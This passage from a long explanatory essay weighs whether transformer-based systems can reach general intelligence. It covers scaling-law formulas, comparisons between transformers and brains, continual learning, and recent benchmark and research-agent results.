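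So the claim that transformers can only interpolate is false, if interpolation means relying on the similarity of inputs. Methods based on similarity do work after the transformer's layers have processed the cells, with random forests (a standard method that combines many decision trees) scoring at least 94 per cent. It may therefore be fair to say that the transformer interpolates between representations it has learned. But this no longer implies a limit, because the transformer had to learn the rule to build those representations.

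The experiment shows much less about large language models. The data determined the missing entry, and the rule was exact and very simple. In the main experiment, Gray also fed the transformer's probabilities back in as input for the next step, which ordinary training on text does not do. A second experiment used ordinary next-token training on chains of two operations, with one combination withheld. Average accuracy across all 49 combinations was 41.8 per cent, against 4.3 per cent for the best similarity method. However, a program that worked out each operation from the training examples and then tried every pair got nearly everything right. Gray claims only that transformers can learn something they were never directly shown, and does not claim that today's chatbots do this.

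### The Chinchilla formula

None of this tells an engineer how good a larger model will be. For that, engineers use a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of training data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted this one:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

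$L$ is the average loss per token, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The other terms are the penalties for having a limited network and limited data. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their approach by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. With the constants they published, the formula gives

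$$1.69 + \frac{406.4}{(7\times10^{10})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(1.4\times10^{12})^{0.28}} \approx 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.94.$$

A loss of 1.94 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 14 per cent, while a perfect predictor would give it about 18. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher, an earlier model with four times as many parameters and about a fifth of the data. The two models took about the same computation to train, and Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks. Engineers had been making their models too large for the amount of data. Under a scaling law from 2020, a tenfold increase in computation called for a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by a factor of about 3.2.

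The published constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colours in a graph and found that the formula fitted them badly. One cause was rounding. Hoffmann and colleagues had found a $\beta$ of 0.2849 but printed 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13 per cent for a typical dataset. The other was that their fitting program had stopped too early, because it averaged the errors instead of adding them up. Besiroglu and colleagues' new fit is

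$$L(N,D) = 1.82 + \frac{482}{N^{0.348}} + \frac{2085}{D^{0.366}}.$$

For Chinchilla, the corrected formula predicts a loss of about 1.97, close to the original formula's 1.94. But it puts Chinchilla only 0.16 above the lowest possible loss, compared with 0.25 in the original, so it leaves less room for improvement. The original formula also implied training on about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla used 20. The corrected formula agrees with 20, which supports the original practical advice. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also supports that advice.

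Many engineers still fit the formula this way, although *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) notes that the method's starting values are only rules of thumb. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the formula closely matches the data it was fitted to, but that its predictions get worse for models trained with much more computation. Even if the formula holds, returns diminish quickly. With the corrected constants, giving Chinchilla ten times the parameters and ten times the data would take a hundred times the computation and lower its loss from 1.97 to about 1.89.

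### Lower loss and new abilities

A drop of 0.08 in the loss can hide large changes, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum. If a model raises the probability it gives to the correct answers from 10 per cent to 100 per cent, its average loss falls by only 0.00023. Steady progress can also look sudden when a problem takes many steps. A model that gets each of ten steps right 80 per cent of the time solves the whole problem 11 per cent of the time. If it improves to 95 per cent per step, it solves the problem 60 per cent of the time.

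This makes particular abilities much harder to predict than loss. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that accuracy on a task often follows a simple curve in controlled experiments, but that sudden new abilities and noisy measurements often break the pattern in realistic ones. Models sometimes get worse at a task as they grow, or get worse and then better, according to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026). One analysis cited in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) found that as few as 39 per cent of tasks scaled reliably. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) explains that if performance changes direction at some size, no curve fitted to smaller models can predict the change.

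Loss still contains a lot of information about ability. *Small-Scale Experiments* describes evidence that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even if they differ in size or design. Engineers may therefore be able to predict that two models will have the same abilities, but not what those abilities will be. The scaling law alone is not enough to show whether larger transformers will become AGI or stall.

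### More reinforcement learning

Chinchilla's formula covers only next-token training. Khatri and colleagues looked for a similar law for reinforcement learning, on which developers have been spending far more. OpenAI used over ten times as much computation for it on its o3 model as on o1. Khatri and colleagues describe the share of problems a model solves, $R$, after an amount of computation $C$, as

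$$R = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}.$$

The model's performance starts at $R_0$ and approaches a ceiling, $A$. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the amount of computation needed for half of the total gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. When fitted to the first half of a run that took 100,000 hours of chip time, the curve closely predicted the second half.

The ceiling applies to one model and one training recipe, which limits what it implies about reaching AGI by adding computation. Storing the numbers in the last step of the network more precisely raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, and a larger model also had a higher one. However, the predictions were for mathematics problems of the same kind as those in training. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) extended two runs to nearly twice the computation they had used for fitting, and found that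 predictions held up well for mathematics but less well for coding and planning.

Cheng and colleagues also investigated whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more often. They compared how many problems a model solves in one attempt with how many it solves at least once in 1,024. If a model has a probability $p$ of solving a problem, its chance of solving it within $N$ attempts is

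$$1 - (1-p)^{N}.$$

If $p$ is one in a thousand, the chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts is 64 per cent. In most of the comparisons, especially in mathematics, training raised the score for one attempt but lowered the score for 1,024. The models had become more reliable but less varied. The planning puzzle BoxNet was an exception. Training one model on mathematics raised its BoxNet score from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent for one attempt and from 34 to 51 per cent for 1,024.

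They then compared the methods the models used on 240 questions. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training, but 12.7 per cent of the trained model's answers used a method that hadn't appeared in the original model's 16 attempts. The original model may still have used those methods occasionally, because 16 attempts have a 72 per cent chance of missing a method that a model uses 2 per cent of the time.

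This distinction should count for little in an argument about AGI. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so even an untrained transformer has a tiny chance of writing any given proof. If any chance above zero counted as an ability, training could never add one. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts is of little use if nobody can tell which attempt is right, so training that raises the rate to one in two is a real gain, whether or not we call it a new ability.

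### Longer reasoning

Developers can also use more computation after training, by letting a model reason for longer. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four systems that work on a task over many steps, on four benchmarks, with limits from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. All four kept improving as they used more tokens. The study measures quality in Elo points, the scale used to rank chess players, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Making ten times as many independent attempts and keeping the best gains exactly 400 points, because the larger batch is ten times as likely to contain the best attempt. Working longer on one attempt gained more than making new attempts at first, but eventually gained less than starting again would have.

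More reasoning can also reduce accuracy. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two fairly small models from early 2025 on 60 competition mathematics problems, and their accuracy peaked at about 12,000 tokens of reasoning and then fell. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) cites a study of systems that carry out tasks, in which a higher reasoning-effort setting didn't improve accuracy, or reduced it, in 21 of 36 combinations of model, system and benchmark. These results are consistent with Merrill and Sabharwal's proof that a longer chain helps a transformer with the right parameters, because training may not have found those parameters.

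Even where longer reasoning helps, further gains soon require many more tokens. If each tenfold increase in tokens brings at most the same improvement as the one before, going from 10 million tokens to 100 million takes another 90 million tokens, nine times as many as all the earlier progress combined.

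## How transformers resemble brains, and what brains do that they do not

We can't tell from scaling laws whether larger transformers will become generally intelligent, so some researchers compare transformers with brains, the only kind of system that already is. The brain is evidence that a particular machine could be generally intelligent only to the extent that the two share whatever produces general intelligence. Having cells that pass electrical signals to one another is not enough, because heart muscle has them too and isn't intelligent.

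Nobody knows which features of the brain produce its intelligence, so both the similarities and the differences between brains and transformers are uncertain evidence. By Kokotajlo's test, a brain feature that a machine lacks counts against the machine only if AGI needs that feature and engineers will struggle to add it.

### Predicting brain activity from language models

Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, gave 43 language models the same text that people had read or heard while researchers recorded their brain activity. They then tried to predict the recordings from the activity inside each model, using a weighted sum:

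$$\hat{y} = w_1a_1 + w_2a_2 + \dots + w_na_n.$$

The $a$'s are the outputs of the model's artificial neurons, and $\hat{y}$ is the predicted response at one electrode or in one small patch of brain. Schrimpf and colleagues chose the $w$'s using part of the text, then measured the correlation, $r$, between the predicted and actual responses to the rest.

Brain recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model of the brain's language system couldn't reach a correlation of 1. Schrimpf and colleagues estimated the highest correlation that any model could reach, called the noise ceiling, and divided by it:

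$$\text{brain score} = \frac{r}{r_{\text{ceiling}}}.$$

The best model, OpenAI's GPT2-XL, scored close to 100 per cent on two sets of recordings and 32 per cent on the third. These scores are percentages of low ceilings, which were correlations of 0.32, 0.17 and 0.20. Even the highest ceiling, 0.32, accounts for only about 10 per cent of the variation in a recording, since $0.32^2 \approx 0.10$. On the third set, GPT2-XL's correlation was about $0.32 \times 0.20 = 0.064$, which accounts for less than half of one per cent.

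Models that were better at predicting the next word tended to have higher brain scores. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence that the brain's language system is built for prediction. Even untrained models with random parameters scored well above chance, which seemed to show that something about the transformer's design was brain-like.

Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, analysed the same recordings and found simpler explanations. In the main dataset, people read passages of three or four sentences, with one brain scan per sentence. Scans taken close together look alike whatever the person is reading. Earlier studies had split the sentences at random into training and test sets, so a test sentence often had neighbours from the same passage in the training set. The researchers built a predictor that contained no information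 about language, only which scans came from the same passage and how close together they were. It beat GPT2-XL, and it accounted for 81.5 per cent of what GPT2-XL could explain in one experiment and 62.7 per cent in the other.

When each passage was kept whole, so that its sentences were all in the training set or all in the test set, the untrained model no longer added anything to what a sentence's length and position in the passage explained. For the trained model, length, position and a fixed vector for each word explained most of the match with the brain. Word senses and sentence structure explained a little more.

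Pasquiou, Lakretz and colleagues found in *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data* (2022) that a model's skill at predicting words was not a good guide to how well it fit brain data. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) argues that the match between models and brains has to do with language, but also reports that positional information is key to it.

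The strictest test so far, *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026), required models to beat controls such as random features and their own features shifted in time. None of 146 comparisons passed. The test could detect a real likeness, since one brain recording passed a similar check against another. Jia doesn't conclude that language models can never align with brains. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026) is slightly more favourable, with 67 of 432 results surviving the controls, but the average gain per participant was indistinguishable from zero.

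Even a perfect brain score wouldn't show that a transformer works like a brain, since a calendar predicts the temperature fairly well without working like the atmosphere. The recordings also come from people understanding ordinary language, which transformers already handle well, so they can't show whether a transformer learns a new job the way a person does.

### Attention and the hippocampus

The likeness between attention and one kind of memory is more exact. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, helps people form new memories of events. Park (2026), in *Position*, describes how part of it can rebuild a whole memory from a fragment, so that the word "summer" brings back a beach, the sand and the sound of the waves. Neuroscientists call this pattern completion and often model it with a Hopfield network, which stores patterns and recovers the one closest to a cue.

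In 2020 Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues showed that a modern version of the Hopfield network uses essentially the same formula as attention. If the network has stored the patterns $x_1, \dots, x_m$ and receives the cue $q$, it returns

$$q_{\text{new}} = \sum_{i} p_i\,x_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{\beta\,x_i\cdot q}}{\sum_j e^{\beta\,x_j\cdot q}}.$$

The cue acts as the query, and each stored pattern acts as both key and value. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily the best match is weighted. Suppose the network has stored $(1,1,1,-1)$, $(1,-1,-1,1)$ and $(-1,1,-1,-1)$, and the cue is $(1,1,0,0)$, with the last two entries missing. The first pattern scores 2 and the others score 0. With $\beta = 2$, the weights are about 0.965, 0.018 and 0.018, so one step of attention fills in the missing entries and outputs roughly $(0.96, 0.96, 0.93, -0.96)$.

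James Whittington and colleagues later showed that a transformer is closely related to an existing model of the hippocampus and the area around it. When they replaced the usual code for position with one the network learned, some of its units came to resemble grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves.

This likeness is between a transformer and a model of the hippocampus, and the model may be wrong. Almost any good memory system, including a search engine, also has to find stored items by similarity. An ordinary transformer's keys and values disappear when the conversation ends, whereas the hippocampus can help to store a memory for decades.

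### The Dragon Hatchling

A computer can retrieve every earlier key and value from a stored list, but a neuron has no such list. *The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues, 2025) proposes a language model that works without one. It consists of artificial neurons that affect one another only through direct connections. Training sets some of the connections, which then stay fixed. The others change as the model reads, following the psychologist Donald Hebb's rule that a connection strengthens when activity in one neuron leads to activity in another.

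A simplified version shows why this can replace attention. Suppose that each token $t$ has a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$, and that reading it adds $v_tk_t^{T}$ to a table of connection strengths, $\sigma$. When a query $q$ later passes through those connections, the result is

$$\sigma q = \Big(\sum_t v_t k_t^{T}\Big)q = \sum_t (k_t\cdot q)\,v_t.$$

The connections replace the list of keys and values, and each value is weighted in proportion to how well its key matches the query. This is attention without the softmax.

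Kosowski and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Pathway, report that their model rivals a transformer of GPT-2's design when both have the same training data and between 10 million and a billion parameters. They also found individual connections that strengthened whenever a particular concept came up. But a billion parameters is small by current standards, and many designs that do well at that size fall behind at larger ones. They claim to have found one possible way for neurons to produce speech, and nobody has shown that the brain uses it. On the model's timescale, the changes in its connections correspond to minutes in a brain, so it doesn't provide lasting memory.

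### The global workspace

Nobody designed the most striking likeness between transformers and brains. According to global workspace theory, the brain contains many specialised processes that work separately and unconsciously. A small amount of information at a time enters a shared "workspace", where all of them can use it. This is supposed to explain why people can talk about and reason with some of what their brains are doing, but not the rest.

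In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic published evidence of something similar in its Claude models. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal activity that a model was ready to put into words. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right],$$

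where $h_\ell$ is the vector at that layer and $h_{\text{final}}$ is the vector that determines the model's words, at the same position or a later one. The slope shows how a small change at the layer would affect what the model says. Averaging over a thousand prompts picks out what the activity disposes the model to say in general, and removes the quirks of any one context. Gurnee and colleagues call the activity they found in this way the J-space.

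The J-space turned out to do much more than prepare words. When researchers asked a model to work out $3^2-2$ while writing an unrelated sentence, the J-space contained 9 and then 7. In another test, a model read a passage in Spanish and the researchers replaced "Spanish" in its J-space with "French". The model then said that the passage was in French and gave the franc as the country's old currency, but it kept writing in Spanish. Suppressing the J-space reduced accuracy on multi-step questions to nearly zero but barely affected the model's ability to judge whether a review was positive. Accuracy in mathematics fell much less if the model could write out its working. According to Anthropic, fluent speech, simple facts and correct grammar don't depend on the J-space.

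Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuroscientific version of the theory, discussed the work with Anthropic before publication. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they call it a landmark but list several differences from brains. In people, information enters the workspace suddenly and completely, which they call ignition. Gurnee and colleagues tested for this by blending the vectors for two countries. Early layers reflected the blend, while later ones settled sharply on one country. Dehaene and Naccache find this promising but think ignition still needs to be fully demonstrated. The J-space holds about 25 active words at once, which may amount to only about six ideas. Human working memory holds three or four items. Signals in the brain travel in loops that can sustain a thought, whereas a transformer's signals pass through its layers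 once for each token. The transformer does get a loop of sorts by reading back the text it writes.

This is better evidence than the brain scores, because Gurnee and colleagues changed the activity and saw the predicted effects. It suggests that training on text can produce an organisation that neuroscientists had proposed for flexible thought. But they were looking for a workspace, and their tool, which they describe as approximate, can find only concepts that have a one-word name. Global workspace theory is also contested. Even if the theory is right, it applies to other animals as well as humans, so having a workspace can't be enough for human-level intelligence.

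### Data and energy

By about the age of 13 a child has heard fewer than 100 million words. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1 on about 15.6 trillion tokens, more than 150,000 times as many. The corrected Chinchilla formula shows how badly a standard transformer would do on a child's share. With 100 million tokens, the penalty for limited data alone is

$$\frac{2085}{(10^{8})^{0.366}} \approx 2.5,$$

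so the loss couldn't fall below about 4.3, however large the model. That corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 1.4 per cent, against 14 per cent for Chinchilla. The formula is a rough guide this far from the data behind it, and it assumes that the model reads each text about once.

The BabyLM Challenge is a competition that asks researchers to train models on at most 100 million words. In its first year, 2023, the winning design outscored models trained on trillions of words on the competition's language tests. Much of the gap in basic language skill therefore comes from how engineers usually train models. Most attempts to copy a child's progress from easy to hard material failed. In 2024 the organisers found that entrants who used more computation generally did better, which suggests that computation can partly replace data. None of the entries that learned from pictures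 as well as words beat the organisers' own example models.

These small models know far less than Llama, and the competition doesn't test whether they could learn medicine. But AGI doesn't need to learn from as little text as a child does. A machine that had to read a million books to become a good doctor would still be a good doctor. It would fail to meet the definition only if it needed a million examples for each new task, because most new jobs don't provide that many. Transformers can already learn simple tasks from a few examples in their input, so the harder problem is getting them to learn difficult skills this way and retain what they learn.

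The gap in energy use is bigger and has even less bearing on the definition. A brain runs on about 20 watts, or about 5,300 kilowatt-hours over 30 years. Training the largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.8 million hours of chip time at up to 700 watts, or roughly 21.6 million kilowatt-hours, about 4,000 times as much. But Meta had to train the model only once and can copy it, whereas every person has to grow up separately. Using a model can take little energy. Google reported in 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini assistant took 0.24 watt-hours, enough to power a brain for 43 seconds, though long reasoning takes much more. As with the first aircraft, inefficiency affects only whether people can afford the machine.

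### Bodies and world models

Words are only a small part of what a child takes in. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, likes to make this point with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the two million fibres of the optic nerves each carry about a byte a second, the child has received

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2\times10^{6} \approx 1.2\times10^{14}\ \text{bytes}$$

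through the eyes. Llama's 15.6 trillion tokens, at about four bytes each, come to half of that. Counted this way, the child has had more data than the model.

It doesn't follow that a mind needs this data. Video is very repetitive, and people born blind receive almost no visual data but still become generally intelligent. Turing made a similar point about Helen Keller. But Keller had touch and a body to act with, which a model trained only on text lacks.

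LeCun thinks that predicting text is the wrong way to reach human-level AI. He wants machines to learn a world model, which predicts what will happen next if the machine takes a given action. The machine can then compare possible actions before choosing one. He also thinks it is a mistake to predict every detail. A driver needs to know whether the car ahead will turn, but not how each leaf beside the road will flutter. In LeCun's design, one network turns the present scene into a summary, $s_t$, and another predicts the next summary from this and an action, $a_t$. Training reduces the error

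$$\lVert P(s_t, a_t) - s_{t+1}\rVert.$$

The network could reduce the error to zero by giving every scene the same summary, so training needs a further safeguard against this. To plan, the machine searches for a series of actions whose predicted result is close to the summary of its goal.

In June 2025 Meta, where LeCun then worked, tested this approach with a system called V-JEPA 2. It learned from more than a million hours of internet video and then from less than 62 hours of video of robots. Given a picture of the goal, it could make robot arms pick up and move objects in laboratories that weren't in its training data. This supports LeCun's claim that world models are useful, but the networks inside V-JEPA 2 are transformers. He objects mainly to predicting text, and someone who expects transformers to lead to AGI could accept much of his design.

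Systems closer to ordinary language models have also learned to control robots. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a transformer, π0.5, that could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never encountered. It had learned from web images and text as well as robot data, and it still made mistakes that a person wouldn't. The definition of AGI leaves out physical tasks, so clumsy robots don't show that AGI is out of reach, though their clumsiness would matter if the same weakness affected a model's reasoning about the physical world.

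AGI has to predict the consequences of actions, and the dispute is about whether it can learn to do so from text. Dehaene and Naccache point to a transformer trained only on written chess moves, in which a researcher found an internal map of the board and an estimate of the players' strength. So predicting text can produce a model of what the text describes. However, the moves of a chess game completely determine the position on the board, while most descriptions of a kitchen leave out nearly everything in it.

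LeCun has a separate argument about errors. If a model has a probability $e$ of going wrong at each token, and can never recover, its chance of a correct answer after $n$ tokens is

$$(1-e)^n.$$

With an error rate of 1 per cent per token, a thousand-token answer would be right about once in 23,000 attempts. LeCun's formula is correct, but he wrongly assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake. Models trained to reason often detect their mistakes and go back to correct them. If a model catches 99 per cent of its errors, the effective rate falls to 0.01 per cent, and the chance of a correct answer rises to about 90 per cent. LeCun's argument therefore applies mainly to tasks in which a model can't detect its mistakes.

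### Learning that lasts

Continual learning means acquiring lasting new knowledge and skills during use, without losing old ones. People do it all the time. A standard language model's parameters stay fixed during use, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero for storing long-term memories.

Engineers can't simply leave training switched on, because neural networks tend to forget old skills as they learn new ones. A model with two parameters shows why. Suppose its output is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and both parameters start at 1. For the input (1, 1) it gives 2, which is correct. It is then trained to give 3 for the input (1, 0). Only $w_1$ affects this answer, so gradient descent raises $w_1$ to 3, and the model now gives 4 for the first input. The model forgot the first answer because it was trained on the second alone. Training on both together would have found $w_1 =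 3$ and $w_2 = -1$, which gets both right.

Researchers have known about this problem since the 1980s and have no general solution, which is some evidence that it is hard. But recent work with large models has made progress. In 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a language model new facts, then tested it on old ones. Ordinary training cut its score on the old facts by 89 per cent, and a popular method that adjusts fewer parameters cut it by 71 per cent. When they gave the model a large bank of memory slots and changed only the few most relevant to each new fact, the score fell by 11 per cent, and the model learned the new facts equally well. Learning facts is easier than learning a job, so this shows only that one part of the problem may have a fairly simple solution.

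People who expect extensions of transformers to be enough also propose leaving the parameters unchanged, since a model can keep its recent experience in its input and write notes for later. An input of a million tokens fills up in under three hours at 100 tokens a second, so a year-long project would depend heavily on the notes. Notes are good for recording facts and decisions but much worse for passing on a skill, such as playing the violin. Developers could also regularly retrain a model on records of what it has done. If the next version could do the new job without losing its old abilities, the system as a whole would have learned the job, though more slowly than most people would.

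The definition of AGI includes learning but not low energy use. A machine that could never keep a new skill wouldn't qualify, unless it could relearn everything it needed each time.

### Park's case for explicit memory

Park thinks that better training or longer inputs won't fix this, because transformers have the wrong kind of memory. Psychologists distinguish implicit memory, which includes habits and skills such as riding a bicycle, from explicit memory of facts and events. Implicit memory builds up slowly through practice and works automatically, while explicit memory can form after a single experience, with the help of the hippocampus. Park argues that language models learn implicitly, because training makes small corrections over a vast number of examples, but that planning, logical reasoning and awareness of one's own knowledge all rely on explicit memory. In this view, a model that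 multiplies correctly is like someone moving abacus beads by rote.

Park sets out eight requirements for an artificial version. The system turns each experience into a sparse code, $S$, in which most entries are zero, so that similar experiences don't get mixed up. It strengthens the links, $A$, between entries that are active together. Later, part of a code is enough to recover the whole:

$$S^{\text{retrieved}} = f(A\,S^{\text{partial}}), \qquad Y = P^{T}S^{\text{retrieved}}.$$

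Here $f$ keeps only the strongest entries, and $P$ turns the code back into the original experience, $Y$. The system must be able to do this after one exposure, and must be able to forget. Prediction errors must not be the main cause of changes to the memory, which rules out updating it by gradient descent.

The need for lasting memory is the strongest part of the case. The claim that reasoning depends on the hippocampus is weaker, and one of the studies Park cites is evidence against it. In 1997 Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people whose hippocampi had been damaged early in life. The three couldn't reliably remember what had happened that day, yet they had attended ordinary schools, learned to read and write, and picked up a good deal of general knowledge. Park counts general knowledge as explicit memory, so explicit memory of some kind may still be essential.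 But these people acquired that knowledge with badly damaged hippocampi, which makes it harder to argue that a machine needs a copy of a healthy hippocampus.

Park also has to explain why language models do so many things that human implicit memory can't. Park's answer is that they learn from far more text than any person could read, and that gradient descent adjusts each parameter more precisely than a brain can. That may be true, but if implicit learning on this scale goes well beyond what it achieves in people, we can no longer use human limits to predict where it will stop.

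As a fair test, Park suggests training a model on addition and the definition of multiplication, with no multiplication problems, and seeing whether it can multiply. Another proposed test requires the model to keep track of a changing situation without writing down its working, on the grounds that writing it down would turn the task into a chain of automatic steps. But people also use paper for long calculations, and the definition of AGI doesn't forbid written working.

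Park wants to add explicit memory to language models, not replace them, so the disagreement with those who expect extended transformers to succeed is smaller than it first appears. Some neuroscientists' theories suggest a similar arrangement, with the language model acting as the slow-learning cortex and a new module as the hippocampus. Park objects that language models lack the cortex's flexible knowledge, and warns that the module might not help if the model's own reasoning is automatic. However, suppressing the J-space in experiments removed multi-step reasoning and left fluent language intact, which is hard to explain if everything a language model does is automatic.

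## Whether transformer-based systems show that general intelligence can be built, or already has been

The differences between brains and transformers matter less if transformers can manage without the missing features, which can be checked by testing what they can do. Some people conclude from the results that transformers are improving so fast that AGI will eventually follow. Others conclude that AGI has already arrived, which would settle the debate, since a machine that exists is possible in principle, affordable, findable and reachable by present methods. But supporting this second conclusion requires a system that meets a definition of AGI now, while supporting the prediction requires only a trend and a reason to expect it to continue.

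### Scores on unfamiliar problems

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games without instructions. Players have to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and then plan how to win. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public, not selected for their skill at puzzles, and found that people could solve all of them. The best AI model at the time scored 0.50 per cent, according to the revised version of ARC Prize's paper on the test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent in July.

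In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got two scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the difference to the harness, the software that connects a model to the test's games. With the Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra also kept its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and used OpenAI's method of condensing long records.

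The lower score is better for comparing models from different companies, because all the models play under the same conditions. The higher one is arguably a better measure of what Astra can do, since people also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. But ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

Before the release, ARC Prize expected models to need many more moves than people, even in games they could solve. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. The median includes only people who finished the level, so it isn't an especially easy standard.

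In July 2025, when Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best model solved about 5 per cent of them. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gives OpenAI's figure for Astra as 97.6 per cent. The scores come from slightly different tests, because Epoch corrected the problems in June 2026 and reduced their number from 50 to 43. That could account for only part of such a large rise.

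Astra does less well on some broader tests. OpenAI reports 57.2 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions across dozens of subjects, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. In February 2026 a reader commenting on Leiter Reports' philosophy blog post *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) cited scores of 2 to 14 per cent on the exam, which were already out of date, as a sign that models had a long way to go. Astra had access to tools, though, so its score may not be directly comparable with those.

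METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In METR's January 2026 table, this was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. A later correction cut the figures for recent models by up to a fifth. METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated a time horizon of "at least 16 hours". Going from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours takes about eight doublings, or one every four and a half months.

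METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the chart can't show how much further the newest models have gone. A 16-hour horizon means that a model fails half the time on METR's tasks that take a person 16 hours, not that it can do everything a person can do in that time.

### Research without an answer key

Progress is much harder to measure on tasks whose results need expert judgement. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found a way to do this with two papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but hadn't made public, so an agent couldn't look up their findings. The team gave the agent each paper's central question, six days, \$3,000 to spend on running the model, further computing credits and access to the web. The agent had to write a paper good enough for such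 a conference, and the original authors then reviewed it.

The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and did all the engineering without human help. The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed ideas similar to those in the original papers, but dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction after that. They asked for dozens of AI reviews of their drafts, none of which recommended acceptance, and mostly responded by adding caveats. They finished with time to spare and more than half of the \$3,000 unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they found nearly all the same problems.

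Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. They had also worked on the question for months, and the study doesn't compare the agents with a person who had only six days. Astra came out later and might do better. Even so, more time may not fix an agent's tendency to keep adding caveats to a failing project.

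Blind peer review would avoid some of these biases, and AI systems have already had a few papers accepted that way. But when NeurIPS sent the same submissions to two separate committees, the results suggested that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. Developers can also submit many papers and report only the successes. If a poor paper has a one in ten chance of acceptance, someone who submits 20 has an 88 per cent chance of having at least one accepted.

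### Trees and staircases

Suppose time horizons keep growing as they have, doubling every $T$ months from a starting value of $H_0$. After $t$ months the horizon is

$$H(t) = H_0 \times 2^{t/T}.$$

If $H_0$ is 16 hours and $T$ is 4 months, models will reach tasks the length of a working month (160 hours) in about 13 months, and tasks the length of a working year in about 28 months. This assumes that whatever has produced the growth so far will continue to do so.

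Hubert Dreyfus thought that AI researchers had relied on assumptions like this since the 1960s. He called their mistake the "first-step fallacy", an idea he credited to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon. The monkey does get closer to the Moon, and its gains in height would look encouraging, but the tree has a top, and practice at climbing doesn't help the monkey travel beyond it.

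The fallacy is to assume that early progress must lead to the goal, but sometimes it does lead there. The best way to tell early on is to ask sceptics which obstacle they expect to stop progress, and then see whether it does. ARC Prize made such a prediction about moves, and a new model overcame the obstacle within six months. Another reader of Leiter Reports wrote that there was no evidence that language models could produce original proofs, and no reason to expect any. In September OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. If the proof survives independent scrutiny, that prediction will have failed too.

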